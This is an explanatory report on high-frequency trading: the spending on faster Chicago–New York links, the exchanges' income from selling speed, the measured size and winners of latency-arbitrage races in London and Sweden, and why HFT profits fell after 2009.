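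In the model in *High-Frequency Trading, Endogenous Capital Commitment and Market Quality* (Wang, 2021), a traditional market maker responds to fast competitors by narrowing its spread and committing less capital. Small trades become cheaper, but the market is less able to absorb large ones. A fund selling a big position could lose even while the quoted spread narrows.

Budish and colleagues claim that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before electronic trading, so the fall in trading costs during the 2000s doesn't refute this. Under their proposed remedy, frequent batch auctions, automated firms would still make markets. They could use computers to manage their holdings and correct their quotes, though only once per auction, and would have much less to fear from a rival whose message arrived a few microseconds sooner.

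## What was built to gain speed, what it cost and how long each lead lasted

When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps, a trading firm may want to buy the matching fund before anyone else does. The futures trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers in Aurora, Illinois, and the fund trades in several New Jersey data centres, including Nasdaq's in Carteret. By convention, these locations are called Chicago and New York. The firm has to learn that the price has moved, decide what to do, get the news across five states and send an order to the exchange. Firms have spent money to speed up each of these steps.

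### The path of one order

The firm co-locates its computers in Aurora and takes the exchange's direct data feed to learn of the move early. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) point out in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* that exchanges tell the two parties to a trade about it before publishing it. A firm with an order already waiting in the futures book could learn of the move even earlier, from its own trade.

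An exchange's choice of building can affect a firm's speed as much as the firm's own engineering. Around August 2010 the Chicago exchange moved its matching computers to Aurora, but its customers' computers stayed in central Chicago, about 60 kilometres away, until January 2012. Until then, a price could travel from Aurora to the city and back to Aurora before going on to New Jersey. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that moving the customers' computers saved some firms up to half a millisecond.

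Ordinary software passes each message through several layers before acting on it, which takes microseconds. Firms therefore put their simplest decisions on programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can arrange for a single task. Part of the speed comes from using a simple rule, such as sending a prepared order if the price has crossed a set level. The chip can also start reading a message before all of it has arrived.

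The journey east took far more time than either of these steps, so shortening it could save the most time. On arrival, the order enters the exchange through a gateway, which checks it and passes it on for matching. The exchange controls this last part of the route and charges for it.

### A cable, then towers

The first fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York dates from the mid-1980s. It followed railway lines and was about 300 miles longer than a straight line, according to Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a straighter cable, 825 miles long, at a cost of about $300 million. Budish says it cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, a saving that people in the industry called an "eternity". Laughlin and colleagues give one-way times of 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds for the fastest earlier route and 6.65 for Spread's, which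 would make the round-trip saving only 1.2 to 2.6 milliseconds.

Spread's engineers could do little to reduce that delay, because light travels through glass at only about two-thirds of its speed in air. A signal takes about 6.5 milliseconds to travel one way through 825 miles of fibre, however good the equipment at each end.

Microwaves travel through air at almost the speed of light, and a chain of towers can run straighter than a cable. AT&T had already opened a microwave relay between the two cities in 1949 to carry telephone calls and television. The Earth's curvature limits each hop to about 70 kilometres, so the route needs roughly 20 hops, and a radio at each tower has to receive the signal and send it on. Most radios on sale in 2010 delayed the data by tens or even thousands of microseconds per hop. Within two years, at least thirteen manufacturers had developed faster equipment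 for this market.

The builders kept quiet about their work, and many registered their networks under companies with names like Thought Transmissions and Coralinks. But they needed government licences, which are public, and Laughlin and colleagues used these to reconstruct 15 complete routes and estimate one-way times of 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds.

The routes varied widely in quality. A route registered to Jefferson Microwave used 20 hops and was only about 9 kilometres longer than the shortest path between its ends. One registered to SW Networks used 77 hops and exceeded the shortest path by 150 kilometres. If both used the same radios, hops and detours added 0.23 milliseconds on the first route and 1.27 milliseconds on the second. At $250,000 a hop, the better-planned route would also have been much cheaper to build, at about $5 million compared with $19 million.

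A licence doesn't prove that a network is working, so the researchers also looked for its effects in trading. For 558 trading days from April 2010 to August 2012, they found the moments when the futures price changed, roughly 10,000 a day in each direction. They measured how orders for the fund in New Jersey changed in each millisecond afterwards. The first responses came after seven or eight milliseconds at the start of the period, six or seven in autumn 2010, and three or four by August 2012.

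| Link | In use from | One-way time | How long it stayed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Networks' cable | August 2010 | 6.65 ms | about four to seven months |
| Private microwave networks | end of 2010 or early 2011 | 4.2 to 5.2 ms | about two years as a group, less for any one network |
| Microwave price data sold by subscription | winter of 2012–13 | at least as fast as the private networks | other providers offered the same within months |

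Spread's lead was short because the first microwave network was working by the end of 2010, according to Shkilko and Sokolov, or in early 2011, according to a rougher estimate by Laughlin and colleagues. Microwave users as a group stayed ahead of everyone else for about two years, partly because regulators limited the number of licences. They also competed with one another and kept refitting their networks to stay in front. Then one provider, which had reserved its network for a few traders, began sending the latest prices between the two cities and selling them to anyone who subscribed.

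In November 2017 the telecommunications company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half of what the cable had reportedly cost. Spread had more than 60 customers but was using less than a quarter of its 432 fibres, according to Converge Digest. Zayo expected the business to earn about $10.5 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation.

The sale price doesn't show whether the cable lost money overall, because Spread had collected fees for seven years before the sale. Spread could no longer sell the fastest route, but its cable was still useful. All 15 microwave networks together could carry about 3.4 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of what fibre carries, and fibre works in the rain. Telecom Ramblings' *Spread Networks Gets Bought Out By Zayo* (2017) described the route as still important, though somewhat less attractive because of the faster microwave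 links.

### Close to the speed of light

Aurora and Carteret are 1,179 kilometres apart, and light takes at least 3.93 milliseconds to cover that distance. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) gives nearly the same figures, about 730 miles and just under four milliseconds. Spread's cable was about 2.7 milliseconds slower than this limit, and the best microwave routes of 2012 were about 0.3 milliseconds slower. Laughlin and colleagues thought that another $5 million or so could bring the better networks within 0.1 milliseconds of the limit. Any further spending could then save at most that remaining 0.1 milliseconds.

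According to Budish, when Spread's cable opened, people joked that the next step would be a tunnel to avoid "the planet's pesky curvature". Laughlin and colleagues calculated that sending a signal straight through the Earth would save only about three microseconds.

Later technologies mostly offered advantages other than speed. By 2016 American traders were switching from microwaves to laser links, which Shkilko and Sokolov describe as more reliable but costly. Laser light travels through air no faster than microwaves. Hollow-core fibre guides light through a channel of air or gas instead of solid glass, so it comes close to microwave speed while keeping a cable's capacity and resistance to weather. But it still has to follow a route on the ground. Satellites are of little use between Chicago and New York, because a signal relayed by one orbiting at 550 kilometres would take about 5.5 milliseconds,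 faster than Spread's cable but slower than the microwave towers. They make more sense over oceans, where nobody can build a chain of towers.

Around the beginning of 2012, orders for the fund in New Jersey began to move in the right direction less than 3.93 milliseconds after the futures trade, before any signal could have arrived. Laughlin and colleagues suggest two explanations: some firms may have learned to predict the next futures trade, for example from the balance of orders waiting in the Chicago book, and others may have sent orders to both places on a schedule. If the first explanation is right, firms that could no longer get the news much sooner had started to predict it, and the speed of light does not limit how accurate predictions can be.

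Laughlin and colleagues put the total cost of these improvements, including five years of running the microwave networks, at more than $500 million, for a gain of about three milliseconds. They also roughly estimated the return. During the 558 days, trades that responded to futures moves came to about 20 billion shares of the largest S&P 500 fund. At about 2.5 cents a share, those trades would have earned $500 million from that fund alone. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every share earned the full price move, but it leaves out all the other securities that follow the futures.

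To capture 95% of that money, a firm needed a one-way time of no more than eight milliseconds at the start of the period and five by the end. A firm that kept its 2010 connection would have dropped out of most of these trades in just over two years.

### What happened when it rained

Rain and snow block microwaves, so when heavy weather hit any part of the route, microwave users automatically switched to the cable and lost their advantage over firms already using it. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020), the published version of Shkilko and Sokolov's study, uses these interruptions as a natural experiment. Traders don't control the weather, so comparing wet and dry periods shows how the speed gap affected the market.

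They matched rainfall and snowfall along the route with trading in exchange-traded funds in 2011 and 2012. Their 2016 draft used readings taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations and data on the 100 most heavily traded funds. They added up the rain from all the stations because a narrow band of storms over Ohio can break the whole chain of towers. Heavy precipitation occurred in about a tenth of the intervals and lasted 49 minutes on average.

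In bad weather, New York prices responded to Chicago about two milliseconds later, the difference between microwave and cable transmission times. Market makers' losses from adverse selection fell by up to 6.7%, and trading costs by up to 5.2%. The average effective spread in the draft's sample, which is twice the distance between the trade price and the mid price, was 1.9 cents a share, so the saving was at most about a tenth of a cent a share. That is tiny for one investor, but it adds up across all the trades in a heavily traded fund.

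Bad weather could also affect trading through people rather than radios, since other researchers have found that gloomy weather makes investors more pessimistic. To test for this, Shkilko and Sokolov looked in the draft at periods when it rained heavily in Ohio but hardly at all towards either end of the route, where most of the traders are. The effects remained. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the towers, had no effect.

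The link between rain and trading costs also disappeared after the winter of 2012–13, when anyone could subscribe to microwave prices. By then a storm slowed everyone who relied on those prices and no longer closed a gap between them and other traders. Trading costs fell around the same time, as they had during storms, and the number of trades rose. This is weaker evidence than the rain, which came and went hundreds of times, because it rests on a single comparison of the three months before the change with the three months after, and other things may have changed too.

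Trading became cheaper both when the fastest firms slowed down and when others caught up with them, which relative speed explains better than absolute speed does. In *Raining on Their Parade*, Harts (2016) replied to the draft on behalf of the Modern Markets Initiative, an industry group for high-frequency trading. He read the draft as a case for making fast technology freely accessible and widely available, and the subscription result supports him on that point. But most investors were never going to build towers, and they paid slightly more to trade while a few firms were ahead.

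The Stockholm study seems to contradict this, but the firms that bought the speed there were mainly market makers. The microwave users between Chicago and New York, on balance, used their lead to trade against other people's stale quotes.

Neither study shows what would happen if sniping stopped altogether. When the towers failed, the fast firms were still racing everyone else over the cable.

### Who was paid

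Cable and tower owners, radio and chip makers, and engineers all took a share of the money spent on speed. Budish suggests that skilled people may have been the most important expense. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that the 15 microwave networks paid around $10 million a year to rent tower space. Exchanges were in a better position than any of these suppliers, because a firm can choose between cables but has only one way into an exchange.

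In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) start from the puzzle that American stock exchanges earn almost nothing from trading itself. In 2015 the exchanges charged each side of a trade about a hundredth of a cent per share on average, and most of them paid their biggest customers slightly more than they charged them. Exchanges earn so little because every American exchange can trade every listed stock, and traders can see and reach the best price anywhere, so an exchange that raises its trading fee loses orders to the others.

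Exchanges don't face the same competition when they sell speed. A fast connection to Nasdaq is useless for reaching a stale quote on the New York Stock Exchange, so each exchange is the only seller of speed for the races on it. A firm that wants to race on every exchange has to pay each one.

In the theory, paying for speed works as a tiebreaker. When several firms react to the same news, the exchange processes messages from the paying firms first. A fast firm that refuses to pay loses every race to those that do, so paying is worthwhile as long as the fee is less than what the firm expects to win. The exchange can therefore raise the fee and collect part of the winnings without taking any market risk.

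In the earlier example, six firms spend the whole prize of 90 cents a minute on speed, so they make no profit. If a third of that spending goes to the exchange for co-location and data, the exchange collects 30 cents a minute.

Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main American exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in share trading in 2015. They used company filings to add up the exchanges' income from data, co-location and connections, then subtracted the exchanges' share of revenue from the slower public feed. Assuming growth of 10% a year, they put the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

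The 2015 estimate is reasonably solid, but the later one is an extrapolation. Some of the money comes from brokers and investors who want detailed data but don't compete on speed, so the total overstates what exchanges earn from the speed race. But it covers only American shares, not futures.

Nasdaq's income from co-location and connections grew by about 16% a year from 2006 to 2017, though trading firms' revenues were falling for much of that time.

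Trading firms can't buy a lasting lead from an exchange. American law requires exchange fees to be fair and not unreasonably discriminatory, so an exchange can't auction the fastest connection to a single firm, and the theory assumes at least two buyers. But an exchange can sell better and worse connections. Budish, Lee and Shim cite a 2015 account of four levels of co-location at Nasdaq, in which the most expensive was about two microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost about ten times as much. Any firm could buy the top level, so those that did gained an advantage only over firms on lower levels, and they had to keep paying for it. The exchange kept its position through every change of technology, so it has a reason to leave the race as it is.

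### News sold early

A firm can also gain time by getting the news itself sooner. In 1865, as Laughlin and colleagues recount, the financier James Fisk had a telegraph line built to Halifax, Canada, so that he could signal a fast steamship to leave for Britain with instructions to bet against Confederate bonds as the American Civil War ended. More recently, publishers themselves have sold early access to news that would soon be public.

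The best-known case is the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, which can move share prices. The news company Thomson Reuters paid for the right to distribute it and released it in stages. The public got the figure at 10:00 a.m. and ordinary subscribers at 9:55. A few clients with fast computers paid extra to receive it two seconds before the other subscribers, which was ample time for a program to trade on it. Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second early release in July 2013, during an inquiry by New York's attorney general.

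President Donald Trump often announces policy on Truth Social, a social network owned by Trump Media & Technology Group, a company he founded. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that it would sell faster access to posts from the site's top accounts through a product called Truth API, according to CBS News' *Trump Media to sell faster access to top Truth Social accounts*. *Trump Media says Wall Street are paying up to $100K* (Sunil, 2026) reports that by August 11 more than ten customers had signed up to pay $60,000 to $100,000 a month for a feed that delivers posts a fraction of a second before the public sees them. Customers later included the trading firms Jump Trading and Susquehanna.

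Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Adam Schiff asked the SEC to determine whether the arrangement breaks securities law, arguing that early access for Wall Street would erode confidence in the fairness of markets. Prior (2026) reported in *Trump Media (NASDAQ: DJT) Interim CEO Defends Truth API* that the company's interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn, defended the arrangement on television as standard industry practice.

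McGurn has a point about the method, since exchanges and news companies have long charged more for faster data. But that comparison is a weaker defense of the content being sold, because a university that pays for a survey produces information that would not otherwise exist, whereas a president's decision on tariffs is government policy.

For a trading firm, the feed works much like co-location. It has more than ten subscribers, so each one gets the news a fraction of a second before the public but still has to race the others. A fast firm that doesn't subscribe risks leaving stale quotes for subscribers to trade against. Revenue has been small so far. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Only Thing Driving Truth Social's Revenue* that Truth API brought in $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, although the service had started only in August. At the quoted prices, a firm would pay between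 $720,000 and $1.2 million a year.

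## How large the prize is and who wins it

A firm that pays for microwave links and co-location is betting that races will bring in more than it spends. The $75 million a year that Budish and colleagues found between Chicago and New York came from one pair of securities, so it is weak evidence about a whole market. Measuring every race in a market is harder, because ordinary market data record only the messages that change the order book. If a firm tries to trade against a stale quote and arrives too late, the book doesn't change and the attempt goes unrecorded. Researchers can see the winner's trade, but without the losers' messages they can't distinguish it from any other trade.

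### Finding the losers

The exchange notifies the firms that lose a race. Snipers mostly send immediate-or-cancel orders, and if the exchange can't fill one at once, it discards the order and tells the sender. A market maker who tries to withdraw a quote that somebody has just taken gets a message that it is too late to cancel. Aquilina and colleagues used these failure messages to identify the losers of each race. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to get the data from the London Stock Exchange. The data cover all messages in the shares of the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest listed British companies, for nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. They include 2.2 billion messages over 43 usable trading days.

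The study counted a race when at least two traders went for the same stock at the same price and on the same side of the book, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade rather than cancel an order.

The traders also had to act at the same time, which is harder to define. If one message arrives well after another, its sender may be reacting to the first trade rather than to the news behind it. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the quickest firms needed at least 29 more to respond. Two messages closer together than this total must both be responses to something earlier. The researchers calculated this limit separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

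By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, which covers the 100 or so largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Almost none of these races were coincidences. If messages had arrived at random, a pair that could form a race would have landed within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day.

The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because it went through a slower gateway. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day in a typical FTSE 100 stock, and about 22% of the index's trading volume took place during races.

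### Two pounds at a time

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the price in the race with the mid price ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick per share, or roughly £2 in total. The median race was worth nothing, and 29% of races in the whole sample lost money by this measure. Sniping is therefore less certain to make money than in the model of Budish and colleagues, where the signal gives the security's exact value. Even so, excluding races that broke even, about 70% made money at horizons of up to a second, well above the 51 to 52% share of winning trades that Virtu's chief executive has described.

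Multiplying the averages back up gives a check on the totals.

| | FTSE 100 | FTSE 250 (the next 250 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537 | 70 |
| Stocks in the sample on an average day | 101 | 246 |
| Races per day | 54,261 | 17,232 |
| Average value of a race | £1.95 | £1.55 |
| Races × value × 43 days | £4.55 million | £1.15 million |
| Reported daily profits × 43 days | £4.55 million | £1.15 million |

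The totals agree, at about £5.7 million for the nine weeks. The published figures are therefore consistent with each other, but this doesn't show that the researchers identified the right races. At the same daily rate, races on this one exchange would be worth about £33 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues give a higher estimate of about £60 million for all British share trading, because London's main exchange handled only part of it.

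### What investors pay

Race profits equal a cost of 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading outside races, or about £5 on a trade of £100,000. The average trade was just over 3 basis points from the mid price, so an investor trading that amount paid about £32 in all.

Market makers have to recover from ordinary trades what they lose in races. If the races stopped, competition should lower the cost of an ordinary trade by the same amount:

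0.53 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 0.17

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that ending latency arbitrage would make trading 17% cheaper. The figure is calculated from theory, since nobody had tested the effect of stopping the races in London. It also assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving.

Ordinary adverse selection was a bigger problem for market makers than races were. Races accounted for about 31% of price impact, which is how far the mid price moves in the trader's direction after a trade, and trades outside races accounted for the rest.

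The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same time.

| Rule for counting a race | Races per FTSE 100 stock per day | Share of all volume | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traders within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Three traders within the main time limit | 229 | 12% | 10% |
| Two traders within the main time limit | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| Two traders within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
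| Two traders within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

A 50-microsecond limit misses real races. A 3-millisecond limit includes slower firms that were racing, but it also leaves time for traders to respond to the first trade. The main rule is a sensible compromise, but the saving could easily be half or twice the estimate it gives.

Bill Harts, who spoke for the high-frequency industry, said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". That is hard to defend as a claim about frequency, given the hundreds of races a day found in each large stock. He has a better case if he meant that ordinary savers needn't worry. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the cost is too small to affect a household's retirement decisions, but a fund that trades billions of pounds a year pays the same rate on a much larger sum.

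### From London to the world

The worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year comes from applying the London rate to other exchanges. Over the nine weeks, race profits rose and fell with trading volume, which explained 81% of their daily variation. Aquilina and colleagues therefore multiplied worldwide volume by 0.42 basis points. This rate is lower than 0.53 because it spreads the same profits over all trading, including the races. For 2018 this gives $4.8 billion, which implies world trading of about $114 trillion. The narrowest and widest rules in the table above give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion.

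A relationship that held on one exchange for nine weeks may not hold elsewhere. About $2.8 billion of the estimate is for American exchanges, but it relies on a rate measured in London. That rate may be too low for America, where shares trade on more exchanges and a price change on one can leave stale quotes on many others. On the other hand, some of the volume figures include opening and closing auctions, which have no races of this kind. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options. It is good enough to show that the prize is in the billions of dollars, but not to give a more exact figure.

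American exchanges would have earned roughly $0.9 billion to $1.05 billion from selling speed in 2018 if that income grew by 10% a year after 2015, as Budish, Lee and Shim assumed. That is about a third of the estimated American prize, although some of the income came from customers who didn't race.

The rate is more than a decade old, and continuous trading in public order books has since lost market share to auctions and private dealing, so multiplying the rate by today's total trading volume would be a mistake. Any regulator could repeat the measurement with its own exchanges' messages, but Aquilina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, most regulators didn't collect those messages.

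### Who wins, and from whom

In London, six firms won 82% of the races in FTSE 100 stocks. One of the six was also the first loser in about 85% of races, so they were mostly racing each other. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in 18%, while the next won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. No firm won every time, as one would expect if several had nearly equal machines and luck decided many of the races.

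Four of the six mostly sniped, and the other two also supplied many of the quotes.

| | Four firms that mostly sniped | Two firms that did both | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races won | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Value taken from stale quotes | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Value of the stale quotes that others took | 11% | 31% | 58% |

The largest flow, 34% of the value traded in races, went from traders outside the top six to the four snipers. But the snipers also took from their closest rivals, and about 40% of their trading in races was against quotes posted by the top six.

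About 10% of races ended with the quote's owner cancelling in time, compared with one in six in the earlier example with six equally fast firms. Most of the stale quotes in London belonged to slower traders, who tried to cancel in about 8% of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35% for the top six. Slow traders can still afford to post quotes if the spread is wide enough. In the example, a slow market maker would collect 90 cents a minute from investors and lose all of it to snipers, but it would break even because it spends nothing on speed.

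Fast firms also lost money on stale quotes. The top six firms lost an average of 1.7 basis points on quotes taken in races, and the others lost 1.9. Both groups made a little on quotes taken outside races.

### Speed or rank

The London data cover nine weeks on one exchange, so they can't show how a change in speed affects a firm's income over time. The Swedish study is better suited to this because it follows 16 firms for five years across all the venues where they traded. Baron and colleagues measured the time between someone accepting one of a firm's waiting orders and the firm's next order that traded immediately in the same stock on the same exchange. They based the firm's speed each month on its fastest 0.1% of these reactions. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

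Faster firms earned more. But once the researchers accounted for a firm's rank, its reaction time in microseconds no longer helped predict its revenue. The table gives their estimates after adjusting for firms' strategies and position sizes.

| Speed rank that month | Estimated revenue per day |
|---|---|
| Outside the top five | 10,900 kronor |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 kronor |
| Fastest | 51,000 kronor |

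The fastest firm's revenue was worth about $6,500 a day at the end-2014 exchange rate. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is large, but the estimates are imprecise. The top-five advantage is only weakly statistically significant, and the model explains about a quarter of the variation in revenue. Much of the difference between firms therefore came from something other than rank. For example, firms that kept their positions small during the day earned more.

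The fastest firms made their extra money mainly by trading more. The fastest firm traded about 680 million kronor a day by the model's estimate, compared with about 200 million for a firm outside the top five. Revenue per krona traded had no stable relationship with speed.

Faster firms might still earn more for some other reason, such as having better programmers who also write better strategies. To test this, Baron and colleagues looked at the Stockholm exchange's co-location upgrade of September 2012 and an earlier one in March 2011. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. The average daily revenue of the firms that moved up rose from about 9,500 kronor to 52,800, while the others' revenue barely changed, from 31,600 to 32,800. The result held whether the researchers compared the two weeks before and after the upgrades or the twelve weeks before and after.

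With only seven firms, one or two unusual cases could produce much of that difference, and Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The firms also chose whether to buy the upgrade. A firm that had just improved its trading programs might have been more willing to pay for a faster connection, and its revenue might have risen without it.

A simulation can separate the effect of speed rank from that of skill by giving every trader the same strategy. *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies* (Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial market with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones. The fast traders tried to predict the price from the balance of waiting orders. They bought when buy orders made up more than about two-thirds of the shares in orders near the best prices, and sold when sell orders did. They differed only in their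 distance from the exchange, which ranged from the same building to the other side of the United States.

Over 600 simulated days, the closest of ten traders to the exchange made an average of $2,681 a day, while the second closest lost $3,297 and the farthest lost $24,474. The closest trader usually made money even on days when it was quite far from the exchange, and the second closest usually lost money even when it was near.

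In another experiment, Byrd and colleagues kept one trader about as far from the exchange as the other side of Manhattan and varied a rival's distance. Once the rival was closer than the fixed trader, moving it even closer did not increase its profit. As soon as it was farther away than the fixed trader, its profit began to shift to the fixed trader.

This is strong evidence about the artificial market and weaker evidence about real ones. The simulated traders all follow one rule and keep using it however much they lose, whereas real firms would change strategy or quit. Real firms also watch different signals and are sometimes lucky. In London the prize went to six firms, and the leader won only about a fifth of the races.

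### Whether the leaders stayed ahead

High-frequency trading revenue in Sweden was about as concentrated in late 2014 as in early 2010, even though more firms had entered and the leaders had become much faster. Under ordinary competition, rivals should have caught up and taken some of the leaders' revenue. Baron and colleagues tested this with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' shares and equals 1 if one firm takes everything and 0.33 if three firms share equally. The index started at 0.35 and ended at 0.34. It dipped to about 0.28 in between but had no downward trend.

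The researchers calculated the index for each day and then averaged it, so it shows that a few firms took most of the revenue on a typical day, but they could have been different firms from one year to the next. In a separate test, a firm whose revenue was well above average one month kept, on average, about 63% of that lead the next month. Luck alone wouldn't produce that, but if the lead kept shrinking at that rate, less than a tenth of it would remain after six months. Some firms probably had lasting strengths that slowed the decline, but the test doesn't measure them.

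Firms new to a stock earned less from it than established firms did, by about 1,900 kronor a day in the first month and about 3,050 in the second. They were also slower, by 23 to 135 milliseconds on average over the first three months, and more likely to stop trading the stock. These newcomers include experienced firms that already traded other stocks, so the result is only indirect evidence of how hard it was to start an HFT business.

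American futures provide a second case. In *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012) found that HFT firms together made more than $23 million in August 2010 from one contract, the E-mini future on the S&P 500. In a 2014 version of the study, Baron and colleagues followed 85 HFT accounts in that contract over two years. Revenue was again concentrated among a few firms, with no decline after they adjusted for market conditions. New entrants earned less and left more often.

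In the futures study, accounts that mostly accepted other traders' offers earned an average of 91% a year beyond what standard measures of risk would explain, compared with 23% for those that mostly posted offers. The first group made about 45% of its revenue at the expense of other HFT accounts. Since all trading in this contract takes place on one exchange, the researchers could see every trade. But they identified HFT accounts partly by their very high trading volume, which probably left out some that had tried high-frequency trading and failed.

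These studies found a lower cost to other traders than the London study did. Total HFT revenue was about 0.22 basis points of other traders' volume in the futures contract and 0.11 to 0.43 in Sweden, compared with 0.53 from races alone in London. At least part of the gap arises because, when one HFT firm snipes another, the gain and the loss cancel out in total HFT revenue, while the London figure counts the whole gain.

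### Revenue and profit

None of these studies measures the firms' profit after all costs. The London figures leave out the cost of machines, connections and staff, and the Swedish and American figures are trading revenue. In theory, the entry of new firms and spending on speed could eliminate all the profit while revenue stayed just as concentrated.

Baron and colleagues examined the public accounts of five firms, including Virtu and Jump Trading, to see whether revenue was a fair guide to profit. Between 2009 and 2015, the firms kept 27% to 65% of their trading revenue after trading costs. Technology and other fixed costs took a similar share at large and small firms, so higher revenue probably meant higher profit.

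But the cost breakdown doesn't list staff pay separately, and Budish suggested that may be the most important expense in the race. The five firms are also a poor sample of everyone who tried, because they were successful enough to have public accounts. And a firm can have high revenue for reasons other than speed, so the accounts don't show what it cost to be the fastest. In Sweden, the fastest firm had nearly five times the revenue of a slower rival, but its profit advantage could have been considerably smaller.

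## Why profits fell after 2009 and then rose

High-frequency trading firms earned about $7.2 billion from American stocks in 2009, according to the consultancy Tabb Group. Massa and Chilton reported for Bloomberg in June 2017 that Tabb's estimate for 2016 was $1.1 billion, about 85% less. Meyer, Bullock and Rennison reported in *How high-frequency trading hit a speed bump* that Tabb expected less than $1 billion for 2017. Machines by then carried out most trades in shares and futures, so people had not won the business back.

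These are one consultancy's estimates of the income of mostly private firms, which one article describes as the revenue of HFT companies and the other as the revenue of market makers. In Parsons's *HFT: Not so flashy anymore*, a strategist at a software company puts industry profits close to $5 billion at their 2009 peak and probably under $1 billion by 2017, spread over many more firms. Both accounts show a steep fall, but the consultancy's figures are described as revenue and the strategist's as profit. The choice of starting year also makes the fall look steeper, because the 2008 financial crisis had set off unusually violent price swings.

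### Calm markets, competition and costs

Traders blamed the fall in profits on three things, and the one with the best evidence is the calm in markets after the crisis. The VIX, an index of how much movement in American share prices the options market expects, reached a 23-year low on June 2, 2017. The daily moves of the S&P 500 were the smallest in 50 years. In the first half of 2017, the number of shares traded was also 12.2% lower than a year earlier. Fewer trades gave high-frequency firms fewer chances to earn the spread, and the firms had fewer stale quotes to exploit because prices jumped less often.

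The evidence that competition reduced profits comes mostly from people in the business. Doug Duquette of the software company Vertex Analytics told Meyer and colleagues that many firms had reached the same speed and were chasing a limited number of good trades. Euromoney's *Equity markets*, from 2017, says the high-speed traders themselves crushed margins. In the Swedish data, the leading firms kept their share of HFT revenue as new ones entered. That doesn't rule out competition as a cause, because competition can shrink total revenue by narrowing spreads and still leave the same firms with the largest shares.

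Costs rose. Wolverine Trading, a Chicago firm, complained to regulators that its data fees from the NYSE had increased by more than 700% in eight years, or about 30% a year. Connecting to an exchange such as the NYSE or Nasdaq cost between $10,000 and $22,000 a month per connection. Higher costs help explain why firms with falling revenue gave up, but they can't directly explain Tabb's figures, because firms count revenue before they pay for data and connections.

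Virtu's results show both pressures. Its net income fell from $197 million in 2015 to $158 million in 2016. Its annual revenue was $714.5 million when it went public in 2015. Analysts expected just over $500 million for 2017, even though Virtu had bought a large rival that year.

### Sales, mergers and closures

Some firms failed for reasons that had little to do with this squeeze. Van der Moolen, a Dutch firm that had once been among the NYSE's main specialists, went bankrupt in 2009, the industry's most profitable year by Tabb's estimates. Its failure was part of the displacement of human dealers by machines. Most of the later failures were automated trading firms that lost to similar competitors.

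Getco was one of the largest HFT firms, but its margins had shrunk by the time it merged with Knight Capital in 2013, after a software failure had nearly ruined Knight. Virtu bought the combined company, KCG, in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. DRW, a large Chicago trading firm, bought the assets of Chopper Trading in 2015 and later acquired RGM Advisors. Teza Technologies sold its high-speed business and turned to managing a hedge fund, saying it had become harder to make money in HFT. Interactive Brokers, which had helped invent electronic trading, gave up making markets in options after losing $22 million on market making in the first quarter of 2017. Mocho Trading opened and closed within about a year.

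The largest firms could tolerate thin margins because they traded in high volume and ran many strategies. Sam Mehta, a former executive at Sun Trading, thought mid-sized firms could not survive at such low volatility.

The sale prices offer some evidence of what buyers valued. Quantlab paid between $20 million and $30 million for the Teza business, according to Parsons. Virtu paid more for KCG, but most of the difference reflects the size of KCG, which had more than five times as many employees as Virtu. Virtu already had fast machines, so it was buying KCG's customers, including institutional investors and the platforms that serve small investors, and a sales force that could persuade other traders to license Virtu's technology.

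Firms also began to share the cost of speed. DRW, IMC and Jump Trading were among the owners of Go West, a chain of towers, fibre and undersea cable from Chicago to Tokyo. They built one route together instead of competing ones, and planned to rent out the spare capacity. An HFT executive who had considered an earlier proposal for a Chicago–Tokyo link recalled answering that "our first choice is nobody builds it", because once it was built everyone would have to pay for it. Budish and colleagues model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing a route reduced what the firms spent on the race, but they could still race one another once the data arrived.

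### How revenue could fall while the prize remained

The fall is consistent with Budish and colleagues' finding that faster machines leave the prize for speed unchanged, because the prize can still rise and fall for other reasons. Between Chicago and New York, the profit per opportunity held steady, but the number of opportunities varied with volatility.

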